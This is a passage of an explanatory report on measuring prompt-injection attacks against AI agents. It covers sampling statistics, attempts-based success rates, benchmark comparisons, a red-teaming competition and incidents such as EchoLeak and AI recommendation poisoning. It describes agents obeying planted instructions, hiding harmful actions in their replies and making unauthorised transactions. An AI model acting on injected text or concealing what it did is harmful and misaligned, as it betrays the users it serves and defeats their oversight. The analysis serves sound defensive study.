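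Claude Code told the developer about the file in roughly two thirds of its final messages. OpenCode mentioned it mostly in its reasoning, which developers may never read. In 18 sessions OpenCode called the file an attack in its reasoning, but it mentioned the file in only four of the final messages.

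## Why does the same manipulation succeed on one run and fail on the next?

In *Bad Memory*, Haiku 4.5 printed the access key in 80% of sessions in one set of ten and 60% in another. The same underlying rate could easily have produced both results. If the true rate were 70% both times, the number of sessions that printed the key would differ by at least two nearly half the time. This doesn't explain why the same rule produced different results from one session to another.

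### Sampling and temperature

Before each token, the model gives every candidate a score. The software divides the scores by the temperature, converts the results into probabilities and draws a token at random. Suppose the office manager's assistant is about to name a supplier, and only Alder and Birch have a realistic chance. If g is Birch's score minus Alder's, and T is the temperature, then

P(Birch) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g / T))

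Suppose g is −2.2 when neither page is doctored (all the scores here are invented). At a temperature of 1, Birch has a 10% chance. If Birch doctors its page and raises g to −0.2, its chance rises to 45%. Alder is still the more likely answer, so the attack fails for most managers who ask, but another may get Birch from the same context. Birch would have won 10 runs in 100 without the doctored page, so the manipulation accounts for only 35 of its 45 wins.

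The table shows Birch's chance at other temperatures, with a third column for a page that pushes Birch just past Alder.

| Temperature | Honest page (g = −2.2) | Doctored page (g = −0.2) | More persuasive page (g = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 48% | 52% |
| 1 | 10% | 45% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 40% | 60% |
| 0.1 | Almost 0% | 12% | 88% |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The last row is the arg max rule, under which Birch wins only once g passes zero. A low temperature therefore protects the manager if the attack leaves Alder ahead, but makes the attack more reliable if it puts Birch ahead.

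A real recommendation takes more than one draw, because the assistant usually writes some reasoning before it names a supplier. If that reasoning happens to start with warranties instead of prices, it could move g further than Birch's page did. The chance that a run ends with Birch is an average over many possible lines of reasoning.

### Variation at temperature zero

At a temperature of zero, the software takes the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random. The same context should then always produce the same answer, but on most services it doesn't. Horace He explains the main reason in Thinking Machines' September 2025 post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can slightly change the total. A server processes several users' requests together as a batch, and the size of the batch affects that order.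 One user's scores therefore vary slightly with how busy the service is, even though other users' text doesn't enter her context.

The post reports that the large open model Qwen3-235B gave 80 different answers when asked 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the software added numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a speed test with a smaller model, this change increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

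Rounding errors this small matter only when two candidates are almost tied. They wouldn't affect the choice of supplier at g = −2.2, but they could if an attack had brought g very close to zero. A long answer also contains many tokens, and the top candidates for any of them might be nearly tied. Once one token differs, the model generates the rest from a different context. The Feynman test counted distinct texts, so it doesn't show how often rounding changes a decision.

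Agents also vary between runs in ways that no temperature setting removes. Search results change from day to day, a supplier updates its page, and the assistant saves new notes to its memory. Two runs of what a user would call the same task therefore often have different contexts, and the same planted sentence can be more likely to succeed in one than in the other.

### Luck, or a different scenario?

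An attack with an average success rate of 45% might have a 45% chance in every scenario, or it might succeed every time in 45% of scenarios and never in the others. A second attempt would raise the attacker's chance of success to about 70% in the first case but add nothing in the second. The average doesn't distinguish these cases, so researchers have to run each scenario many times.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) ran 50 contests between an attacking program and a defending one in each of 21 scenarios, using the open model gpt-oss-20b. The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in seven scenarios, between 22 and 48% in five, and less than 20% in nine, including three where it never succeeded. If every scenario had the same odds, a success rate measured over 50 runs would rarely be more than about 14 percentage points from the average, so most of this spread must come from real differences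 between scenarios. The three zeros don't prove that those scenarios are safe, because an attack that works 5% of the time has about a 1 in 13 chance of failing 50 times in a row.

### Success within k attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in the others. The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, so

success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

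The security company Gray Swan tested several models with 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* charted the results in November 2025, and Willison's *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (2025) lists the values. The table compares them with the formula's predictions, which are based on each model's rate on one attempt. All five models used their reasoning modes.

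| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts, measured | 10 attempts, formula | 100 attempts, measured | 100 attempts, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% | 63.0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 53% | 72.4% | Over 99% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 58% | 85.6% | Over 99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 74% | 92.0% | Over 99% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 74% | 87.8% | Over 99% |

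The formula overestimates the attack's success rate for every model. Differences in the odds of success between scenarios would explain this, because extra attempts are wasted on scenarios where the attack has already succeeded and achieve little where it rarely succeeds. For the same average success rate on one attempt, any variation in the odds between scenarios lowers the success rate within k attempts.

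A simple mixture of scenarios reproduces the Opus 4.5 figures. Suppose the attack never works in 37% of scenarios and works on 7.5% of attempts in the other 63%. It would then succeed at least once in 4.7% of scenarios after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred. This is only an illustration, because the mixture has two adjustable numbers to match three measurements, and other patterns of unequal odds could fit about as well.

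The mixture also shows why the curve flattens. Before the first attempt, the attacker's chance in a randomly chosen scenario is 4.7%. After ten failures, the probability that the scenario is one of the immune ones has risen from 37% to 56%, and the chance for the next attempt has dropped to 3.3%. The chance drops because the failures are evidence that the scenario is a hard one, not because the model has learned anything between attempts.

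A defender can make the opposite mistake. If they test one of the vulnerable scenarios ten times, they will see no successful attack 46% of the time, and may conclude that the scenario is safe.

Anthropic reports a second test in the system card for Opus 4.5, the document that describes the model's safety testing. An automated attacker called Shade planted instructions in coding environments and revised them over as many as 200 attempts. With the model's standard thinking mode, the attack succeeded 0.7% of the time on one attempt and 17.5% of the time within 200. If every attempt had an independent 0.7% chance of success, the rate within 200 would be about 75%. Shade learns from its failures, so it should have done better than that. The lower rate suggests that some environments were much harder to attack than others.

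In a similar test on computer use, the success rate of a single attempt against Sonnet 4.5 fell from 28.4 to 18.9% when Anthropic added safeguards, but the success rate within 200 attempts rose from 85.7 to 92.9%. All the 200-attempt rates match fractions of 14, so the apparent increase may be due to a single extra scenario.

### What the benchmark counts as an attempt

The attacks behind the Opus 4.5 figures came from a public competition, and Gray Swan selected ones that had worked on several models. The 4.7% is therefore a rate for strong, proven attacks, not for typical web text.

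Each attempt was probably a different attack. Willison read the chart this way, and the original benchmark's design is consistent with that. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes 4,700 attacks on 44 behaviours, where a behaviour is one harmful goal in one simulated deployment. That is about 107 attacks per behaviour, enough for 100 different attempts. If so, the rise from 4.7% to 63.0% mostly shows the value of trying many different attacks, and doesn't show how often one of them would work if repeated 100 times. Birch could try different versions of its page, but it normally wouldn't find out which had worked.

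It's also unclear whether the figures cover indirect injection alone. The system card has one chart for indirect attacks and another that adds direct injection and jailbreaks. The announcement's chart title refers to "prompt-injection style attacks", which could describe either chart.

Success rates depend heavily on what researchers count. In the competition that produced the attacks, roughly 3.4% of about 1.8 million attempts succeeded. Yet participants found a successful attack for every behaviour on all 22 models, so the success rate per behaviour was 100%. In Anthropic's tests of its browser extension, the attacker gets 100 attempts in each environment, but the reported rate is the share of attacks that succeeded among those the model encountered. That rate was 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with the improved safeguards, which isn't comparable to the 63.0% above.

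### Predicting what happens after 100 attempts

If the attack can never work in the remaining scenarios, the success rate would stay at 63% however long the attacker continued. If it has a very small chance of working in them, a patient attacker would eventually succeed there too. Testing each scenario thousands of times is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to extrapolate from fewer attempts.

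Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give each harmful request its own chance of success, θ. They assume that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Two numbers, α and β, determine its shape. The model is called beta-binomial because the number of successes for a given θ follows the binomial distribution, as the number of heads does in a series of coin tosses. For a large number of attempts N,

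success within N attempts ≈ 1 − C · N^(−α)

where C depends on α and β. A small α means that many requests have odds close to zero, so the attacker makes slow progress on those that remain. If researchers have already measured the rate at n attempts, they can use it as a starting point:

success within N ≈ 1 − (1 − success within n) · (n / N)^α

For Opus 4.5, the share of scenarios that resisted fell from 66.4% at 10 attempts to 37.0% at 100, which corresponds to an α of about 0.25. At 1,000 attempts, the success rate would then be 79% under the formula, 63% under the mixture, and practically 100% under equal odds. Measuring it would therefore roughly distinguish these explanations.

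In their own tests, Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the attack success rate at 1,000. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points according to the abstract, or 1.25 according to the introduction, and the abstract gives 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. A ranking based on single attempts can therefore be wrong when an attacker keeps trying.

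Their model assumes that the odds of success for a request don't change and that attempts are independent. Its fitted values apply only to the attack, model, judge and set of requests that produced them. It also doesn't match the Gray Swan figures closely. A Beta distribution fitted to the Opus 4.5 rates at 1 and 10 attempts predicts about 85% at 100, well above the measured 63.0%.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, a study from Harvard's Kempner Institute, focus on the requests where the model is safest. For a large number of attempts k, they get

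share that still resists ≈ C · k^(−ν) · e^(−μk)

The value of μ depends on the safest requests. If some come arbitrarily close to perfect safety, μ is zero and the share that resists falls as a power of k. If even the safest request has some fixed chance of an unsafe answer, μ is positive and the fall eventually becomes exponential. With μ at 0.01, the exponential factor is 37% after 100 attempts and less than 0.01% after 1,000. The exponent ν measures how rare the safest requests are. The mixture is the special case in which μ and ν are both zero, because some requests are perfectly safe and more attempts don't reduce their share.

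Halder and colleagues tested this on small open models from the Llama and OLMo families. Without an attack, the share that resisted fell polynomially as the number of attempts, k, grew. When they added a string of text optimised to defeat the safety training, the share began to fall exponentially. For a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo 4.5, the decline stayed polynomial even under attack. They also derive both patterns in a mathematical model borrowed from physics, but it has only two possible tokens and differs greatly from a real language model. The main formula assumes a particular pattern of odds near the safest end and holds only as k becomes large, so it doesn't establish how many attempts are needed before the change appears.

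Both studies concern jailbreaks, where the attacker can send another prompt straight away. The competition provides some evidence that agent scenarios are rarely immune, because participants found a successful attack for every behaviour. But they attacked models from early 2025, made an average of nearly 1,900 attempts per behaviour and model, and revised their attacks as they went. A fixed set of attacks could fail on every run in a scenario where an inventive person would succeed.

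### Are the repeated attempts really different?

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found an error in their own experiment that other researchers could easily repeat. They had recorded 100 attempts for each request, but in one part of the study the prompt was the same every time and the target ran at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. The responses differed only because of batching effects like those in the Feynman test. In effect, they had copied one attempt 100 times, so the results couldn't show what an attacker would gain by trying again. They then reran all the tests at temperature 1.

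As a simple check, they recommend dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of attempts. In their corrected main tests, the typical ratio was between 0.97 and 1. A low ratio isn't always a sign of an error, since a filter that blocks every attempt may return the same refusal each time.

The same study shows that an average over attempts can hide how often a persistent attacker succeeds. On the open model Gemma-2-9B, one defence stopped 99.8% of individual attempts and another stopped 95.6%. But within 100 attempts at each request, attackers succeeded on 12 of 100 requests against the first defence and 10 against the second. By a rough calculation, the first defence let through about 20 attempts spread over 12 requests, while the second let through about 440 attempts concentrated on 10 requests.

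Temperature can also change the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds without changing the average success rate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 models under 49 combinations of temperature and other sampling settings, and collected 49 responses to each prompt under each combination. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature.

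In an invented example, 20 of 100 prompts succeed every time at a low temperature and the other 80 never do, so 20% of the prompts succeed at least once whether each gets one response or 49. At a higher temperature, the first 20 might succeed 80% of the time and the other 80 might succeed 5% of the time. The average success rate for one response is still 20%, but 94% of the prompts would now succeed at least once in 49 responses. The supplier formula has the same effect, because a higher temperature helps Birch when it is behind and hurts it when it is ahead.

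Some published comparisons are misleading because they allow one method more attempts than another. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported an 89% success rate for its own jailbreak and 31% for an older one. The new method counted as successful if a second model could pick out a harmful answer from 392 responses, while the older method got one response per prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent a Llama 2 model harmful prompts with no jailbreak, 50 times each at a temperature of 2, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. In another study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% on the same model with about as many attempts. The two studies used different judges, so this comparison is also approximate.

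The judge's errors also accumulate when an attack counts as successful if any one of many attempts works. A judge that wrongly counted 1% of failures as successes, at random, would report a 63% success rate within 100 attempts even if the attack never worked. Such errors can't explain the Opus 4.5 curve, because the same judge would report only about 10% within ten attempts, but they could still make a strong system look considerably weaker than it is.

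Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) propose a stricter measure that counts a jailbreak only if all k evaluations label it harmful. If the evaluations were independent and each labeled an attack harmful with probability p, the attack would pass all k with probability p^k. At p = 45%, it would pass all three evaluations only 9% of the time, but at least one 83% of the time. The strict measure is relevant to an attacker who needs reliable results, while the chance of at least one success matters to someone who needs a single leaked password.

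In one paper's experiments, requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one to count a jailbreak as successful lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. With the judge's temperature set to zero, the stricter requirement didn't lower the rates at all. The paper attributes the entire decline to random variation in the judge's verdicts, so the decline doesn't show that the jailbreaks themselves were unreliable. Some of the tests also used only ten prompts, so one changed verdict would move the rate by 10 percentage points.

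### How the odds combine in an agent

If an attack needs several things to happen in sequence, its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose the assistant opens Birch's page in 90% of runs, recommends Birch in 45% of those, and the manager accepts half of those recommendations. Birch then gets the order in about 20% of runs. The chances at each stage of memory poisoning multiply in the same way.

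An attack's chance of success is the product of the chances of its stages, where each chance assumes that the earlier stages succeeded. Multiplying each stage's overall average instead can give a very inaccurate estimate. For example, suppose half of all assistants always save a false note and act on it, and the other half never do either. Each stage then has an average of 50%, so the product is 25%, but the attack works on half of the assistants.

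Some stages of a manipulation happen on every run. For example, a harness that loads AGENTS.md at startup does so whatever the file contains. The probability that the model then follows the text is separate, and can be close to zero or close to one.

The attacker benefits from repetition because the harness normally sends Birch's page again with every later call. If the planted text had an independent 5% chance of triggering an unwanted order at each call, the chance of at least one such order over ten calls would be about 40%. But the calls in one run aren't independent, because they share most of their context. If the outcome depended entirely on something that stayed the same throughout the run, ten calls would carry the same 5% risk as one.

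The model's own earlier output can also change the odds that the manipulation succeeds. If the model has already written that Birch's page contains a suspicious instruction, that warning stays in the context and may help it resist the instruction in later calls. If it has already recommended Birch, it may be more likely to continue with the order. Something like this may have happened in *Bad Memory*, where Haiku 4.5 printed the key more often once its own program contained the harmful code.

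Anthropic points out that an attacker can also get many attempts from a single page, because every agent that visits it reads the same planted text. These attempts cost the attacker nothing extra and come from different users with different requests. Newer models have lower rates. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives a rate of 0.2% on one attempt for Claude Opus 5. But if that rate applied to Birch's page and 10,000 agents read it, the page would still steer 20 of them on average. The average would be the same if the attempts tended to succeed or fail together, but the actual number could then be much further from 20.

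## How often does it succeed against current systems, in tests and in use?

The 0.2% rate for Claude Opus 5 applies only to one collection of attacks in July 2026. By December, published rates for other models ranged from about 2% to more than 90% for an attacker with 15 attempts. All these rates come from tests, and there is much less evidence about attacks on real users. Most of that evidence concerns attempts whose outcome is unknown.

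### Results for 2026 models

Results from three versions of Gray Swan's indirect injection test have appeared since July. The July figures, which Schneier quotes, come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. The September figures are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The latest figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public site with the company's own test results, as reported in two news articles, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

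| Published | Attacks in the test | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| July, by Anthropic | 1,130 | Claude Opus 5 2.0%, Claude Mythos 5 2.6%, Claude Opus 4.8 5.5%, Claude Sonnet 5 5.9%, Muse Spark 16.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0%, GPT-5.5 20.8% |
| September, by OpenAI | 1,810 | GPT-6 Astra 8.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 27.0% |
| December, by Gray Swan | Private set | Gemini 4 Argon 2.3%, Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7%, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% |

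GPT-5.6 Sol was in both the July and September tests, and its attack success rate was seven percentage points higher in September, twice the gap between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. OpenAI's version of the test had 680 more attacks, which may explain the increase, but the model's settings could also have differed. The 2.0% for Opus 5 and the 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon therefore don't show which model is safer.

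It's safer to compare each new model with Sol on the same test. Attacks succeeded a tenth as often against Opus 5 as against Sol, and about a third as often against Astra, which suggests that Opus 5 resists these attacks better than Astra. OpenAI says the version of Astra it tested had safeguards enabled but doesn't say this about Sol, so some of Astra's improvement may come from protections around the model.

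The largest differences are between closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run, such as Nvidia's Nemotron and Moonshot's Kimi. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, told reporters that a company hosting such a model itself needs to know how well the model behaves by default. In a Gray Swan competition in November, which mixed jailbreaks and injections, Nemotron failed on 11.4% of attempts. If every attempt had that same chance, an attacker would succeed at least once in 15 attempts 84% of the time, so this result is closer to the 94.3% figure than it looks.

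The security company PromptArmor claims in *FrontierBreach* that its benchmark is the only one known to have succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan's 2.5% success rate contradicts this, unless PromptArmor made the claim before that result came out.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI also runs its own tests with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that almost every attack in the commonly used robustness tests already failed against the company's latest models. The Astra card reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injection attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23%, so attacks succeeded 0.21% and 3.77% of the time. The score in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) implies a success rate of 2.87% against GPT-6 Sol, a later model.

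By this measure, Astra's rate was 18 times lower than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but on Gray Swan's attacks it was only about three times lower. The difference in units explains little of this gap. If every attempt had equal odds, the Gray Swan rates would correspond to about 2.1% per attempt for Sol and 0.6% for Astra, a ratio of only 3.5. A more likely reason is that OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker of the GPT-Red type. A model should do best against the kind of attacker used in its training, so the Gray Swan result is probably the better guide to how Astra would perform against an unfamiliar attacker.

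Changing the attacker can reverse a ranking of models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives GPT-Red's success rates against the three GPT-5.6 models as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Sol did worst of the three against GPT-Red but best against Gray Swan's attacks in July.

Sol's rate was much higher in another test in the Astra card. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task in an environment with a simulated message board, where messages encouraged them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI classifies this as a test of unintended communication between agents, but it also fits the definition of indirect injection. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke the behaviour, so 52%, like 3.77%, is not a typical rate for Sol.

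### One developer, several environments

Anthropic reports separate attack success rates for coding, browsing and other computer use, and they differ widely. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed on all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Given 200 attempts, attackers succeeded at least once 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. These last two rates equal 11 and 8 out of 14, so if Anthropic used 14 scenarios, as the rates in its earlier test suggest, the safeguards made the difference in only three.

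VentureBeat reports that Gray Swan's Shade attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 7.03% of single attempts in coding environments, or 2.09% with safeguards. If the tests were the same for both models, coding had become more dangerous since Opus 4.6. But Shade or the environments may have changed, in which case the two models' results don't show whether the model got better or worse.

Professional red-teamers, who are paid to test systems by attacking them, also tried Opus 4.8 in 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of its training. VentureBeat's headline figure for the browser agent is a 31% attack success rate before safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of zero for Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. The matching number suggests these were the same environments.

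This is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that the problem is solved. If 1% of similar scenarios were vulnerable, a test of 129 would still find none about 27% of the time. The test also can't rule out kinds of attack that nobody tried.

A prompt injection attack against Claude Code appeared in August. The agent's Auto Mode replaces requests for the user's permission with an automatic safety check. Anthropic had commissioned an outside firm to test the mode's resistance to prompt injection, and the firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each without a single success. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then built a website and asked the agent to summarise it. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that his attack succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time in a small sample.

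The site contained no instruction to do anything harmful. Rehberger designed it so that the reasonable steps the agent took towards a summary ended with his code running on the computer. Repeating each of the 72 scenarios ten times had shown that those particular attacks failed reliably, but not whether an attack of a different design would fail. Rehberger's rate is also limited, because it shows only how reliable one successful attack was, and he presumably wouldn't have published an attack that never worked.

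### A competition in which the attack had to stay hidden

The rates above count an attack as successful if the agent does what the attacker wants. If the agent says in its reply that it has just sent a user's files to a stranger, the user can at least respond. The public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also required that the agent's final reply not reveal the attack.

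In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and an attacker controls part of a marketing email in the inbox. The attacker tries to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

Gray Swan ran the competition with funding from AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute, and the paper's co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a second judge scored whether its final reply hid the attack. Seven of the 41 scenarios used only the first check, so attacks there didn't have to be hidden.

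Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all models, they succeeded 4.8% of the time against agents that called tools, 3.1% against agents that operated a graphical interface and 2.5% against coding agents. More capable models were only slightly more resistant, and the correlation was too weak to distinguish from chance. The models date from 2025, so these rates are more useful for understanding how attacks work than for choosing a model now.

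The second condition excluded many attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the second judge in about 53% of those cases. When Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its reply passed only 24% of the time. Opus 4.5 thus seems to have mentioned the action more often than Gemini, which gives the user a chance to undo it. Models that resist attacks better don't always hide them less often. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite resisted attacks better than Nova 1 Premier but hid them more often when it gave in.

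Participants could see the whole conversation before they wrote their text, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. A supplier like Birch would have neither advantage. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on success when the agent gets a single turn. That is right as far as the attacker's knowledge goes, but the rates are averages over everyone who took part, including beginners and people trying out bad ideas. An expert with a proven attack could do much better.

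One participant wrote a group of attacks that presented the situation to the model as a simulation with its own controls. With minimal changes, this text worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Once somebody has found such a text, using it against another assistant takes little effort.

### When two rates can't be compared

Across all models in the competition, 3.2% of attempts succeeded. Participants could see the model's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only about a quarter of their attempts. The same 8,648 successes make up 12.8% of submissions.

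The next table does the same for two of the models. The third row is from a later experiment in which the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model.

| What is counted | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that met all the conditions | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Attempts in which the agent took the harmful action, hidden or not | 1 to 3% | About 16% |
| Attacks from the collection that worked when rerun | 2.5% | 45% |
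| Scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded | 35% | 100% |

Any of these figures could be reported as "the attack success rate". Gemini looks 17 times as vulnerable as Opus in the first row but less than three times as vulnerable in the last. For a company deciding whether to let an assistant handle payments, the last row is more relevant if an attacker can keep trying, and the first if the attacker has only one chance.

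Whether the attacks are fixed or adaptive matters as much as the unit. A fixed test replays a set of texts, so its result depends on where the texts came from. In the rerun, attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81% of the time on the other models, while those that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. Only 44 attacks, less than 2% of the collection, had originally beaten Opus. At least half of them worked on it again, accounting for at least 22 of its roughly 67 failures. A collection with more such attacks would have given Opus a much higher failure rate.

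New models also have an advantage on old attacks. People choose attacks for a benchmark because they worked on the models available at the time, and developers can train later models to resist them. OpenAI says earlier models score poorly on its fixed jailbreak test because the prompts were designed to defeat them. Attackers adapt too, so if Birch's text stopped working after an update, Birch could write another.

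Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports on small models that researchers had trained to resist injection. Ready-made attacks succeeded on less than 0.5% of attempts. Attackers that rewrote their text about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks. Adaptation probably helped, but we can't tell from these figures how much. The first is a share of attempts and the second a share of tasks, and the researchers had picked those 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them with an unprotected model.

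Tests also differ in whether safeguards are on. In coding, the attack success rate for Opus 4.8 was 7.03% without safeguards and 2.09% with them. The first figure is relevant to a developer building a product on the bare model, and the second to someone using a product that includes the safeguards. Readers can learn little about either model by comparing one company's protected product with another's bare model.

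Finally, an agent may do the harmful thing without any attack, as GPT-4o did when it approved 27% of code changes with no planted text. OpenAI tested its models on workplace tasks made deliberately difficult by ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 38.0%, and Astra at 6.8%. When OpenAI gave the models its policy on asking for confirmation, the rates fell to 7.4% and 4.3%. The rates would be lower in ordinary work. But if Birch planted text in a task like these and Sol then ordered the chairs without approval, Sol might have ordered them without the planted text too.

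Counting accidental successes is less of a problem in the public competition, because most scenarios required a specific action, such as marking one particular email as read, that an agent would rarely take by accident. It matters more for recommendations, where the agent has to choose one of the suppliers anyway and might pick the attacker's without being manipulated.

### What attackers do outside the laboratory

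Google searched a crawl of the public web for planted instructions and counted 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. The security company Forcepoint has also found instructions aimed at AI agents on live websites. These findings confirm that people other than researchers are publishing such text, and Google's count suggests that more of them are doing so.

Neither finding shows how many of these attacks worked. The crawl measures only how much planted text is available. Benchmark success rates don't show how often that text works either, because experts wrote and tested the benchmark attacks, whereas anyone can put a clumsy instruction on a web page. TechRepublic makes the same point about OpenAI's rates, which measure successful attempts in a test environment, not the chance of a breach in a working product.

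In February 2026, Microsoft described a commercial practice it called AI recommendation poisoning. Some companies had put buttons on their websites that offered to summarise the page with an AI assistant. The button opened the visitor's assistant with a prefilled prompt, which asked for the summary but also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft's researchers found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

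If Birch had such a button, a single click by the office manager would send the text to her assistant in the user role, as if she had typed it. The planted preference could then influence a comparison months later. Under Patlan and colleagues' scheme, the attack starts as direct injection and ends as memory injection, although the manager is the victim, not the attacker. She wanted a summary and had no reason to expect a lasting change to her assistant's advice.

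The companies behind these buttons were ordinary businesses, and some may have thought of the practice as marketing. But it fails the test of whether a user who knew about the text would still want it to influence her decisions. Microsoft counted only attempts, so its figure doesn't establish how many visitors clicked, how many assistants saved the preference or whether anybody bought something as a result. Some of these attempts could plausibly have worked, since the experiments by Pulipaka and colleagues show that current assistants can save such notes and act on them later.

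Researchers at Aim Security found EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a serious flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant with access to a company's emails and files. An attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential material and leak that material to the attacker. Cross notes that the victim didn't have to open the email or click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw before the researchers made it public in June 2025 and reported that no customers had been affected.

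EchoLeak was therefore a demonstration, like Rehberger's attack on Claude Code. Unlike most benchmarks, a demonstration proves that an attack is possible against a real product with its safeguards in place. It can't show how often criminals use the attack, and the company usually fixes the flaw after learning about it.

The GTG-1002 espionage campaign had real targets, but its operators gave Claude their instructions directly, so it provides no evidence about indirect injection.

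Cross also cites an IBM estimate that a breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average. If the estimate is based on real breaches, there have been victims. But an average doesn't show how many breaches there were, and a few expensive cases can raise it considerably.

Known victims could also be a small fraction of the total. Users are unlikely to complain about an attack that leaves no sign in the assistant's reply. In the competition, about half the harmful actions that Gemini 2.5 Pro took left no such sign. A steered recommendation is even harder to notice, because the manager receives the chairs she ordered and never sees the comparison she would otherwise have read.

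## How does a builder's context engineering differ from an attacker's manipulation?

The people who built the office manager's assistant also affect the comparison she never sees. They decided which instructions the assistant gets, how many pages it reads and what it remembers about her office, all to influence its answers. Developers call this context engineering.

### What context engineers do

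The term "context engineering" caught on in June 2025. Willison (2025) noted on 27 June that Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy preferred it to "prompt engineering", which most people took to mean typing things into a chatbot. Riley Goodside, whose examples had led Willison to name prompt injection, used "context engineering" as early as 2023, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims context engineering beats prompt engineering when managing AI agents*.

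Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a September 2025 guide, advises builders to find the smallest set of informative tokens that makes the result they want as likely as possible. Brevity matters because models recall information less accurately as the context grows, an effect called context rot.

Anthropic recommends testing a minimal system prompt with the best available model, then adding instructions and examples to fix the failures. A prompt with a rule for every price difference between suppliers would fail on unusual quotes, while "recommend a good supplier" would give the model too little guidance. A few varied, typical examples work better than a long list of exceptions. Anthropic also advises dividing the prompt into labelled sections, though it expects the exact format to matter less as models improve.

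Builders can load information at the start or give the model links and file names so that it can fetch what it needs. Claude Code does both, loading CLAUDE.md files at the start and searching for other files as it works.

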